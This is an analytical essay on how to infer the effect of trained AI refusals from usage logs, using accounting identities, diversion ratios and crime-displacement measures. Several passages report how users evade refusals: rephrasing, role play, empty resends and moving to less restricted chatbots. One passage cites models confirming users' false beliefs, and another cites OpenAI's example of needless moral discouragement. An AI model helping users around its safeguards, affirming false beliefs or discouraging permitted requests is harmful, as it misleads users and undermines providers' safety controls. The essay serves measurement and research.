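# Inferring the Effect of Trained Refusals from Changes in What Users Ask AI Systems

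## Trained refusals and the record of what users ask

AI developers train the models behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some kinds of requests and to discourage others. They also keep records of what people ask those products, which they can use to work out how common each kind of request is. A kind of request may become rarer after the training because users have given up the activity, but also because they have disguised their requests or taken the activity to another product. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that the training changed what people try to do.

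Suppose a provider trains its model in January to refuse requests for fake customer reviews. Before the change, 40 of every 10,000 conversations contained such a request. In July, 20 do. Perhaps half of the people who used to ask have stopped faking reviews. But some of them may have learned to ask for a short story about a happy blender owner, which doesn't look like a request for a fake review. Others may be using a different company's model. Sellers may want fewer reviews in July than in the weeks after Christmas. Or the product may have doubled its traffic by attracting students who don't ask for fake reviews, in which case it receives as many of these requests as before. The amount of fake reviewing differs a great deal between these cases, but all of them are consistent with the drop from 40 to 20.

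### How developers train a model to refuse

Behavioral training means training that changes how a model responds to a kind of request, here by making it refuse or discourage the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The developers first write a policy for each sensitive category, such as illicit wrongdoing or private data, that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. They attach the policy to a user's request, tell a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the unsafe answers. The developers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy text removed from the requests, so that the model learns to answer as if the policy were still there.

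In the next stage the model produces many answers and receives a reward for each. One score, *s*, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, and another, *h*, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

*r = h · s*

In a made-up example, a very useful answer that clearly violates the policy scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a polite refusal with a good alternative scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model toward the refusal. It also pushes the model toward partial help where that is safe, because a bare refusal scores low on *h*. Earlier OpenAI models had learned only to comply fully or refuse outright.

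A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) use the word in the same broad way in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Discouragement is a response that warns, redirects or argues against an activity without necessarily declining to help. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's published rules for model behavior, gives an example in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. One sample answer supplies the plan. The other, which OpenAI classes as a mistake, is discouragement because it begins with ethical questions for the user to consider.

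Refusal and discouragement often occur together. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusal wordings and distinguishes an offer to talk about something else from a "normative suggestion", in which the model proposes an alternative and presents it as better than what the user wanted. The difference between refusal and discouragement affects what a fall in requests could mean, because a bare refusal withholds help without giving the user a reason to drop the plan, while discouragement may give a reason and leave the help available.

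Outsiders also can't always look up when behavioral training began. OpenAI's written rules are usually zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and the training can lag behind. Models' behavior also changes without notice. Dai and colleagues repeatedly asked several models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and in August 2025 they saw GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text rise substantially. Early the next month, GPT-5 began to refuse text on medication abortion. Anyone comparing requests from before and after refusals started needs to know the start date, and a company's announcement is an uncertain guide to it.

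### Filters, bans, age limits and lost access

Providers also restrict use in several ways that don't change the model's training. One is a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and intervenes in some of them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that run alongside a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. The result may look just like a trained refusal, both to the user and to a researcher who later reads the log.

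An account ban stops all of a person's requests from appearing in the log, including harmless ones, at least until the person opens another account, which Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids. Bans can therefore change usage figures independently of training. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which describes the company's tool for analyzing conversations, reports a network of automated accounts that generated spam to influence search engines. Anthropic removed the network, and requests for that kind of spam would then have become rarer even if no remaining user had changed what they asked.

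An age limit shuts out a group of people, such as everyone under 18. (OpenAI also has special rules for how its models should answer users under 18. Training a model to follow those rules is behavioral training, because they shape its responses.) A loss of access goes further, with a company withdrawing a product or closing it to a whole country.

Only training bears directly on the case of the fake reviews, but much of the available evidence comes from the other measures, which often take effect on a known day and are visible to outsiders. Those measures also disrupt users more. A user who is refused a fake review can keep using the same product for email and homework, but one who loses the account needs a new product for everything and may ask for fake reviews there too. Movement after a ban or a closure is therefore likely to exceed what a single trained refusal would cause.

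### From conversations to a usage distribution

A usage distribution is the share of a product's conversations that falls into each category of request. To make one, a provider samples conversations, has a classifier label each one, and counts the labels. Anthropic does this with a tool it now calls Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as what task the user is working on. The tool tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity. In a pilot, three groups of outside researchers each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026.

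One of those samples covered the days before and after the release of a new Claude model so that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could compare usage. The fake-review case calls for this kind of comparison. But each study draws its own random sample and the tool does not follow users over time, so researchers cannot trace a falling share of requests to particular people who stopped asking. To protect privacy, Anthropic also drops any group of conversations that is too small, which can hide a rare kind of request entirely. Anthropic redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards before passing results to the researchers, though it left in most descriptions of what users had attempted.

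A request counts as "attempted" whether or not the model fulfills it. If the model wrote 38 of the 40 fake reviews that users requested before January and writes 3 of 40 afterwards, fulfilled requests have fallen by more than 90%, but attempted requests have not fallen at all. The drop reflects a change in the model; only attempted requests can be evidence of how users behave, and only if the classifier labels what the user wanted instead of what the model delivered. Even a careful classifier mislabels some conversations, and it is most likely to mislabel disguised requests.

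Retries can also raise the measured share of a restricted request just after refusals begin, even if no new users are making it. If a user is refused and tries again in three new conversations, a distribution based on conversations will include all four attempts, but it will include only one if the user retries within the original conversation.

### What a refused user can do

After a refusal, a user can give up the activity or continue it without AI. The user can also resend the request in the same product, rephrase it, or disguise its purpose, or try another AI product, perhaps one whose model fulfills what the first one refuses. A user can do several of these in one evening.

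Users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical details about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, one of which sounds slightly more sinister. OpenAI's o3 model refused the more sinister version and answered the other in full. A user who switched from the refused wording to the other would have obtained all the information, and a classifier that looks for suspicious wording might have recorded one fewer harmful request.

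Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used a language model to classify 3,046 messages that users sent immediately after a refusal, drawn from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Excluding empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request. About 20% escalated, using role play meant to trick the model, manipulation or threats, compared with 6.5% among users whose request the model had granted. Another 8% complained, and about 10% changed the subject. Empty messages could also be a tactic, since sending one makes the model answer again. In one group of conversations where users did this often, the new answer frequently contained what the model had just refused to provide.

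These percentages cover only people who kept writing in the same conversation, so they leave out users who stopped writing and anything users did elsewhere. The collections also over-represent enthusiasts and people testing the models, who may persist more than most users. Within those limits, Kireyev's figures are evidence against the idea that people who stay in a conversation usually drop a request after it is refused.

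It is harder to infer what users did when they stop writing. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) covers 67 cases in which people consulted a chatbot about something they might buy. In 49 of them, the user sent no further relevant message. One user rejected the suggested places to stay because of cost and distance, but nothing in the conversation indicates that the user gave up the trip. No user reported making a purchase or dropping the idea. Although shopping advice differs from a refusal, both leave the same gap in the record, because the activity a conversation was about may continue for weeks after the conversation ends.

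Some people also never make a request because they expect the model to refuse it. Anthropic's public *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids fake reviews. A seller who reads it, or hears from a colleague that Claude won't write fake reviews, may never ask, and the log would then contain neither a request nor a refusal. A study that begins with refused conversations, as Kireyev's does, cannot detect this effect. In a usage distribution, the effect contributes to a lower share of such requests, but it is mixed with every other cause of change in that share. A seller who never asks Claude may still get fake reviews elsewhere, since a colleague who says that Claude refuses may also name a product that will write them.

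### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a change in training is the difference between what users did and what they would have done without the change. Nobody can observe the second part, the counterfactual. Suppose a café takes soup off its menu in March, and by July hardly anyone asks for soup. Hardly anyone would have asked for it in July even if it had stayed on the menu. To tell whether the menu change reduced demand, the owner needs an estimate of July's demand with soup still on offer, perhaps from a similar café that kept it, rather than the figure from March.

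A second difficulty is composition change, a change in who uses a product, which can alter the usage distribution even if no individual behaves differently. If a school opens next door to the café and students fill half the tables, wine will make up a smaller share of orders even though the regulars drink as much as ever. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that early adopters were disproportionately male, that this gap later narrowed dramatically, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. Over the period studied, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use took place within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, so most of it came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users. Composition change is always a possible explanation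 for a shift in usage, but researchers have to check how much of the shift it explains.

The last complication is multi-homing, one person's regular use of several competing products. If a supermarket stops selling cigarettes, a smoker who already shops at a second one can buy them there without an extra trip. People may also divide their AI use among several products. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, shows that technical help made up its largest share of requests on Claude, at 17.0%, while requests for information made up 34.2% on ChatGPT and 42.8% on Grok. The paper concludes that users treat each service as a specialized tool. These shares are weak evidence of multi-homing, because they would also arise if programmers preferred Claude and everyone else preferred something different. A refusal barely inconveniences people who do use several products.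 They can send a request for fake reviews, for example, to a second product and keep using the first for everything else. In the first provider's log, they will look like loyal users who have stopped asking for fake reviews.

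## Where a missing request can have gone

When a kind of request becomes rarer in a provider's log, the missing requests can have gone to only a few places. An accounting identity, an equation that is true by definition, lists them. Suppose that provider A has trained its model to refuse one kind of request. Let *F* be the fall in the weekly number of attempts, fulfilled or not, that A's classifier counts. Then

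*F = S + M + D − R − N*

- *S* is the number of attempts that stopped.
- *M* is the number that moved to another AI product.
- *D* is the number that users still make at A, but in a disguise that the classifier misses.
- *R* is the number of extra retries that the refusals provoke.
- *N* is the number of attempts by people who joined A after the first count.

*S*, *M* and *D* have plus signs because each removes attempts from A's count. *R* and *N* have minus signs because they add attempts to the count, which hides part of the fall.

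*S* includes past requests from people who haven't given up the activity. A seller who now writes fake reviews by hand no longer asks any AI product for them, so the seller's old requests count toward *S*. The same is true of a seller who switches to a related activity that the classifier puts in another category, such as writing forum posts by invented customers. *S* is also a net figure, so it falls by one when a longtime user asks for a fake review for the first time.

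*M* includes only attempts that replace ones at A. A person who always asked both A and B for fake reviews, and now asks only B, adds nothing to *M* unless their requests to B increase. Attempts count toward *M* whether or not B fulfills them. Likewise, *D* includes only disguised attempts that replace open ones. A user who asks openly, is refused and then tries a disguise has still made one open attempt, which the classifier counts as before.

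Suppose A's weekly count falls from 100,000 to 60,000, so *F* is 40,000. The count might have lost 47,000 attempts: 20,000 that stopped, 15,000 that moved and 12,000 that continued in disguise. It might also have gained 7,000, with 4,000 retries from frustrated users and 3,000 attempts from new users. If retries and new users had instead added 47,000 attempts, the count would not have fallen, even though it had lost nearly half of the original attempts.

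The identity sorts attempts by where they went but doesn't show why. *S* includes fake-review requests that end every year after Christmas as well as requests that ended because of the training, and separating the two requires an estimate of the counterfactual.

### Two worlds with the same counts

A's analysts see *F*. They may be able to estimate *N* from account opening dates and *R* from repeated requests by the same account. They know only the sum of the remaining terms, *S*, *M* and *D*.

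Suppose provider A handles 10 million conversations a week before and after the training, with no extra retries and no attempts by new users. The restricted attempts it detects fall from 100,000 to 60,000 a week. In one scenario, users abandon the other 40,000 attempts. In another, they abandon none, but take 30,000 to provider B and disguise 10,000 at A.

| Per week | Before | World one | World two |
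|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that A's classifier counts | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| All other conversations in A's count | 9,900,000 | 9,940,000 | 9,940,000 |
| Disguised attempts among those others | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Attempts that moved to B | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Attempts still taking place somewhere | 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

A's analysts have only the top two rows, which are the same in both worlds, so any analysis of A's counts gives the same result in both. Splitting the counts by day or by country doesn't help, because each day's or country's fall could also consist of either abandoned attempts or moved and disguised ones. The analysts therefore can't tell whether the training cut the activity by 40% or not at all.

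The table assumes that unrelated conversations fill the gap and keep A's total at 10 million. Otherwise, the total would be 10,000 higher in world two, because the disguised conversations stay at A. But 10,000 is only 0.1% of A's traffic. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a news article about the study by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT handled about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and more than 2.6 billion a year later. Traffic therefore grew by an average of more than 3% a week, which would hide a difference of 0.1%.

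To tell the worlds apart, analysts need information from outside A's counts, such as B's count of the same kind of request, which rises by 30,000 in world two. But a rise at B does not prove that users moved there from A, because products also grow without taking use from their rivals. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined daily use at OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps send requests to many companies' models. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, its use rose quickly, but the use of comparable models did not visibly fall. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost traffic while competitors' models did not. Fradkin's data leave out products such as the ChatGPT app and concern new models rather than refusals, but they show that one product's gain can differ greatly from another's loss. If A's users do move to B, analysts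 also can no longer use B as an unaffected comparison for A.

Records that follow the same people across products are better evidence because they show whether someone who stopped asking A began asking B. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used such records to separate circumvention, movement and stopping among visitors to adult websites. A survey is a cheaper substitute. *The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers*, a paper on judging company mergers, points out that economists can combine customer surveys with aggregate sales data. Similarly, A could ask a sample of former requesters where they went and apply the answers to the 40,000 missing attempts, though people who fake reviews may not answer honestly.

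To find the disguised attempts, reviewers would have to reread A's conversations more carefully than the classifier did, because neither B's counts nor a survey about other products would reveal them. In world two, about one in 1,000 of the conversations the classifier did not flag is a disguised attempt, so a random sample of 10,000 of them would contain only about ten. Reviewers would probably find more by reading the recent conversations of accounts that used to ask openly. Counting fake reviews on shopping sites would help show whether sellers who stopped asking AI products had also stopped faking reviews.

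Criminologists face the same difficulty in tracing where crime goes after a crackdown. Hesseling's research review *Displacement* (1994) reports that a few authors think it may be impossible to confirm how much crime has moved, because offenders can change place, method and type of crime at the same time.

### Shares and counts

The two-worlds example uses counts, but providers often publish shares, which also depend on total traffic. If A's traffic doubles from 10 million to 20 million conversations while attempts stay at 100,000, their share halves from 1% to 0.5%. If attempts fall to 60,000 while traffic doubles, their share falls by 70%, to 0.3%, although the count falls by only 40%.

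The number of messages in a category is its share multiplied by the total. Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related messages fell from 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. Multiplying these shares by the daily totals for those months gives about 210 million work messages a day in June 2024 and about 700 million a day in June 2025. Work use more than tripled, but someone who saw only the shares might have concluded that it had fallen.

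An outsider who has a provider's shares but not its totals cannot make this correction. Counts have a different problem, because they can rise as new users join even if each person asks less often. Analysts can avoid both problems by tracking attempts per person in a fixed group of users, if the provider has the records to do so. But that figure would also be the same in world one and world two if everyone who moved their requests to B kept using A for other things.

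### The displacement rate and the diversion ratio

Displacement is the movement of attempts from a restricted product to another product. The displacement rate is the share of attempts that reappear at another product, out of all the attempts that leave because of the restriction. In the letters of the identity:

*displacement rate = M / (S + M)*

Here, both *S* and *M* must exclude attempts that would have stopped or moved without the training. The rate is 0% in world one, where nothing moved, and 100% in world two, where all 30,000 attempts that left A went to B. In the earlier example, where 20,000 attempts stopped and 15,000 moved, the rate is 15,000 / 35,000, or 43%. If 5,000 of the stopped attempts were seasonal and so should be excluded, the rate rises to 15,000 / 30,000, or 50%.

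Disguised requests don't count toward the displacement rate, because users still send them to A. The rate can therefore be zero even when hardly anyone obeys the restriction. For example, if 1,000 people stop asking and 39,000 learn to disguise their requests, the rate is 0% because nobody has moved elsewhere.

Competition economists use a very similar measure, the diversion ratio, to predict whether a merger will raise prices. If many customers who leave one brand would choose the other, a company that owns both can raise the price of the first and keep much of the business it would have lost. Shapiro (1996), in *Mergers with Differentiated Products*, defined the ratio as the fraction of the sales that brand A loses through a price increase which brand B captures:

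*diversion ratio from A to B = sales B captures from A / sales A loses*

Shapiro, then the chief economist for antitrust at the US Justice Department, gave an example in which brand A raises its price by 10% and loses 250 sales. Brand B gains 75 of them, so the diversion ratio is 75 / 250 = 30%. Now suppose that AI provider A loses 200 attempts a week because of its refusals, of which 90 go to provider B, 50 go to a third provider and 60 stop. The diversion ratio is 90 / 200 = 45% to B and 25% to the third provider. Their sum, 70%, is the displacement rate, which economists call the aggregate diversion ratio. They say the remaining 30% goes to the "outside good", meaning that those customers buy none of the products.

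The comparison with a price increase still holds for a refusal. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, show that a drop in quality or the removal of a product can also reveal diversion, provided the change doesn't make the product more attractive to anyone and leaves the alternatives as they were. A new refusal probably meets the first condition among people who want the refused answer. The second fails if B releases a better model in the same month.

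Conlon and Mortimer also show that the diversion ratio between two products depends on what makes customers leave. A slight price increase drives out the customers who were already close to leaving, whereas removing the product drives out everyone. In their analysis of car sales data, diversion to buying no car at all was around 30% lower when a model disappeared than when its price rose slightly. If AI users resemble car buyers in this respect, closing a whole product will send a larger share of attempts to competitors than a single trained refusal would, so a displacement rate measured from a closure will overstate the displacement caused by the refusal.

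The diversion ratio also depends on the unit. Shapiro describes it both as a fraction of customers and as a fraction of sales, and for AI products the two can differ widely. Suppose 100 people each made three attempts a week at A. After the training, 60 of them switch to B, where each makes only one attempt a week because they like the first answer. Then 60% of the people have moved, but B receives only 60 attempts a week, which is 20% of the 300 that A received from the group before.

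When no direct measurement exists, Shapiro suggests a rough estimate from market shares. If customers who leave A choose among the other brands in proportion to their size, the diversion ratio from A to B is

*s<sub>B</sub> / (1 − s<sub>A</sub>)*

where *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>* are the two market shares. If 20% of those who leave give up the market altogether, the result has to be multiplied by 0.8.

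*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American AI users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58.2%, Gemini of 25.4% and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, of 1.8%. Shapiro's formula predicts that 25.4 / 41.8, or 61%, of the people who leave ChatGPT would go to Gemini and only 4% to Grok. This is probably wrong for refused requests, because the formula assumes that no brand is an especially close substitute, while people who leave because of a refusal want a product that will not refuse them.

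In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users from technology forums and professional networks in late 2025. Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, and users of the other leading products did not. Only 26 people rated Grok, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that a less restricted product would receive more of the refused requests than its market share implies.

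Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor and 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools. The rest would stay, some of them on a cheaper plan. So 58% of those who would leave would go to a competitor. This is a kind of aggregate diversion ratio, but it comes from the stated intentions of about 24 people. A price rise also affects everything a person does with ChatGPT, while a refusal to write fake reviews affects only people who want them.

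### The weighted displacement quotient

When police concentrate on one part of a city, crime may move to the streets around it. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, to measure this. It compares three areas: the target area *A*, a surrounding buffer area *B* where displaced crime would most likely go, and a control area *C* that reflects the general trend. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it begins, the formula, as Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, reproduce it, is

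*WDQ = (B<sub>1</sub>/C<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>0</sub>/C<sub>0</sub>) / (A<sub>1</sub>/C<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>/C<sub>0</sub>)*

The denominator is negative if the measure succeeded, meaning that crime in the target area fell relative to the control area. The quotient has its usual meaning only in that case. The numerator is positive if crime in the buffer area rose relative to the control area, so a successful measure that displaces crime has a negative WDQ. At −1 the displacement cancels the benefit, and below −1 the measure has done more harm than good. A positive WDQ means that crime fell in the buffer area too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

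Let the three areas be AI products, with C a product that the restriction does not affect. Suppose attempts at A fall from 100 to 60, attempts at B rise from 50 to 70, and C stays at 200. Then

*WDQ = (70/200 − 50/200) / (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.1 / −0.2 = −0.5*

Half of A's loss has moved to B. With C constant, the WDQ is the negative of the diversion ratio, provided that all of B's gain comes from A.

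The control matters when demand is changing everywhere. If C grows from 200 to 240, the numerator becomes 70/240 − 50/200 = 0.042 and the denominator 60/240 − 100/200 = −0.25, so the WDQ is about −0.17. Demand has grown by a fifth, so without displacement from A, B would have reached 60 attempts and A would have reached 120. B has 10 more attempts than expected and A has 60 fewer, which puts displacement at 10 / 60, or about 17%. Comparing B's rise of 20 with A's fall of 40, without the control, would have put it at 50%.

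The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* adds a companion measure, the total net effect, which gives the result as a number of prevented crimes:

*TNE = [A<sub>0</sub>(C<sub>1</sub>/C<sub>0</sub>) − A<sub>1</sub>] + [B<sub>0</sub>(C<sub>1</sub>/C<sub>0</sub>) − B<sub>1</sub>]*

With the growing control, this is (120 − 60) + (60 − 70) = 50 prevented attempts. The measure counts every attempt equally, even if A would have refused it and B fulfills it, so it doesn't measure harm.

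Neither the diversion ratio nor the WDQ can detect disguise. In world two, nobody stopped, and the true displacement rate is 100%. But A's count falls by 40,000 and B's rises by 30,000, so with a constant control the WDQ is −0.75, and an analyst would conclude that three quarters of the missing attempts had moved and one quarter had stopped.

The choice of B also affects the answer. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that an oversized buffer area includes crime unrelated to the crackdown. Similarly, an analyst who used every other chatbot as B might fail to detect a small shift within their combined traffic. Using only the largest competitor might miss users who went to a smaller, less restricted one.

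The method has often shown less displacement than people expect when applied to real crackdowns. In *The geographical movement of a crime* (2003), Bowers and Johnson conclude that where burglary fell under prevention schemes in England, the benefits were more likely to spread to the surrounding area than the burglary was to move there. Ratcliffe and Breen found a similar pattern after police in Camden, New Jersey, sent extra patrols to crime hotspots in 2005.

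These results count against the assumption that a blocked activity always moves elsewhere, but they may not carry over to AI products, because a chatbot user can switch by opening a new browser tab, while a burglar who avoids one neighborhood has to travel to another and learn its risks. But a diffusion of benefits is also possible among AI products. If A refuses a request, the user may assume that every chatbot would refuse and never try B, so attempts at B could also fall.

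### Who is likely to move

Much of the theory of crime displacement assumes that offenders weigh effort and risk against reward, even if hastily. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) applied this rational choice view to when one crime replaces another. As Ratcliffe and Breen summarize it, the drawbacks, benefits and opportunities of each kind of offense limit what an offender will do instead, so no single rate of displacement holds for all crimes.

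A simple version of this reasoning for AI users says that a person moves to another product if

*p · v > c*

where *v* is what a usable answer is worth to the person, *p* is the chance they see of getting one from the other product, and *c* is the cost of going there in money, time and trouble. Suppose a seller values a batch of fake reviews at $20 and sees an 80% chance that B will write them. The expected gain is $16, so the seller moves even if doing so costs $3 worth of effort. A teenager who wants one fake review as a prank, and values it at $2, expects to gain $1.60 and gives up. The people who move will therefore tend to be those with the strongest motives, and the attempts that stop will include many that mattered little to the person making them.

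The inequality leaves out disguising the request, which may be less trouble than taking it elsewhere. Kireyev found that most people who kept writing after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, which suggests that many users try disguise first. If so, displacement will be greatest where disguise fails, and a provider that gets better at detecting disguised requests may raise its own displacement rate.

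For many people, *c* is low because they already use several products. Awan and colleagues had complete data on this from 170 people, 82% of whom had used two or more in the previous six months. Most respondents in that survey used AI daily, so they are not typical, but Zou's broader survey also found that four in five users had tried a second assistant. Fewer people rely on a second assistant, as only about 43% named different main assistants for different tasks. That figure was 51% among people whose main assistant was Claude and 38% among those whose main assistant was Gemini. All else being equal, the same refusal should displace more attempts from Claude than from Gemini.

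Accumulated context makes it harder to switch to another AI system. Zou mentions conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files, and *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, describes a participant who kept using Gemini for personal hobbies because a new model would have to learn about them from scratch. "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds," the participant explained. People should therefore be slower to move a request that builds on months of conversation about their lives than a request for a fake blender review, which needs almost no such context.

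Both *p* and *v* depend on how good a substitute the other product is. Users have to expect it to fulfill the request, and its answer has to be good enough to use. The quality of the substitute varies by task. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%. If Claude refused a kind of coding request, ChatGPT would be a natural place to try next. ChatGPT might refuse it too, and the user might then stop. That attempt would still count as displaced, because displacement depends only on where people ask.

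People can switch only to products they know about. Nearly everyone in Zou's survey had heard of ChatGPT and Gemini, while 68.5% had heard of Grok and 44.5% of DeepSeek. Ratcliffe and Breen describe familiarity decay, the idea in criminology that offenders are least likely to turn to unfamiliar places, times, targets and behaviors. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that familiar places involve less effort and less risk. If AI users behave the same way, they will take refused requests first to well-known products, even if an obscure one would be more likely to fulfill them.

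Users can also learn about alternatives from each other. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, DeepSeek's users rated word of mouth as their most important reason for adopting it. A seller whom A refuses in January may not switch to a less restricted model until May, when another seller mentions one. A provider that measured displacement in February would miss that switch and count the seller's requests as stopped.

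## Usage trends at a single provider

AI developers publish some figures on how people use their products, and these are often the first public sign that a kind of request has become more or less common. A trend in these figures may mean that users are trying to do different things, but it can also result from changes to the product or to the classifier that labels the conversations.

### How Clio sorts conversations

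Anthropic described its analysis tool Clio in 2024. A language model first summarizes a few aspects of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups them. A model then titles the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. In a sample of one million Claude.ai conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, which made up just over 10% of the sample.

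To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But nobody in an artificial conversation is trying to hide the topic, so accuracy may be lower for users who disguise their requests. Anthropic also warns that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the method is cheap to repeat.

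### How often users ask and how well the model answers

Much as attempted requests differ from fulfilled ones, a report on harmful conversations can measure how often users raise a matter, how often the model answers badly when they do, or a mixture of both. Let *a* be the share of messages in which users raise the matter and *b* the share of those messages that get a bad answer. The share of all messages that get a bad answer is then

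*a · b*

Training acts directly on *b*, while only *a* describes users.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) keeps the two apart. It estimates how many users and messages show signs of distress, and separately how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines:

| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in bad answers |
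|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

Suppose the older model answered 20% of the messages about suicide badly. Since 5 of every 10,000 messages raised the subject, 1 of every 10,000 got a bad answer. A 65% improvement cuts the bad answers to 0.35 per 10,000, but users still raise the subject in 5 of every 10,000 messages. A headline announcing 65% fewer dangerous conversations would correctly report the fall in bad answers (*a · b*) but wrongly imply that users raised the subject less often (*a*).

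The shares of users and messages are single estimates, so they cannot show a trend. OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be comparable, because its definitions and tools keep changing. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) again reports better answers, including a 50% improvement in safe responses in tests with long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. It gives no new estimate of how often users raise these subjects. A fall in that share would not necessarily mean that fewer users were distressed, because some might have stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

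### A rising trend with several possible causes

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report a trend in *Who's in Charge?*. They used Clio to study what they call disempowerment potential, the potential for a conversation with Claude to lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Their main sample was about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out the roughly 93% that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations.

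One week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. It keeps interactions that users rate with a thumbs up or down for longer, so the researchers used more than 500,000 of these, rated between late 2024 and late 2025, to study change over time. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

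Sharma and colleagues considered whether the increase in disempowerment potential came from people discussing riskier subjects, such as relationships and health. Those subjects did make up a growing share of the conversations, but the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within them, so the change of subject cannot explain the whole increase. Users may also have become more willing to disclose that they were vulnerable, and the people who give ratings may have changed. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave a thumbs down for a coding error, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of those that are rated.

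The rise came at about the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened gradually over several months. The researchers do not attribute it to any single cause. A fall would have been just as hard to explain, even if it had followed a new round of training.

Their ratings also combine what users do with how Claude responds. If a user claims that the neighbors are spying through the television, the conversation gets a high rating for false beliefs when Claude confirms the claim and a rating of "none" when Claude corrects it. Training Claude to correct such claims would immediately lower the measured rate, even if users kept making them. The study's separate ratings of user vulnerability are better evidence about users, although they also depend on what people choose to disclose. None of the ratings covers deliberate misuse, because the screening step removed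 conversations where users showed malicious intent.

### How classifier error can produce a trend

Even a label that describes only the user's request will contain errors. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects, and its false-positive rate is the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what the provider sees:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate*

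Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 conversations really contain a request for fake reviews, a true rate of 0.5%. The classifier has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The observed rate is

*0.005 × 0.70 + 0.995 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0040*

or 40 per 10,000. The provider then trains its model to refuse. Nobody gives up, but two thirds of the requesters switch to asking for a short story about a happy blender owner, which the classifier detects only 10% of the time. Its overall sensitivity drops to 1/3 × 70% + 2/3 × 10% = 30%, and the observed rate becomes

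*0.005 × 0.30 + 0.995 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.0020*

or 20 per 10,000. The measured share has halved while the true share has stayed at 50. In the accounting identity, all the missing requests belong to the disguised attempts.

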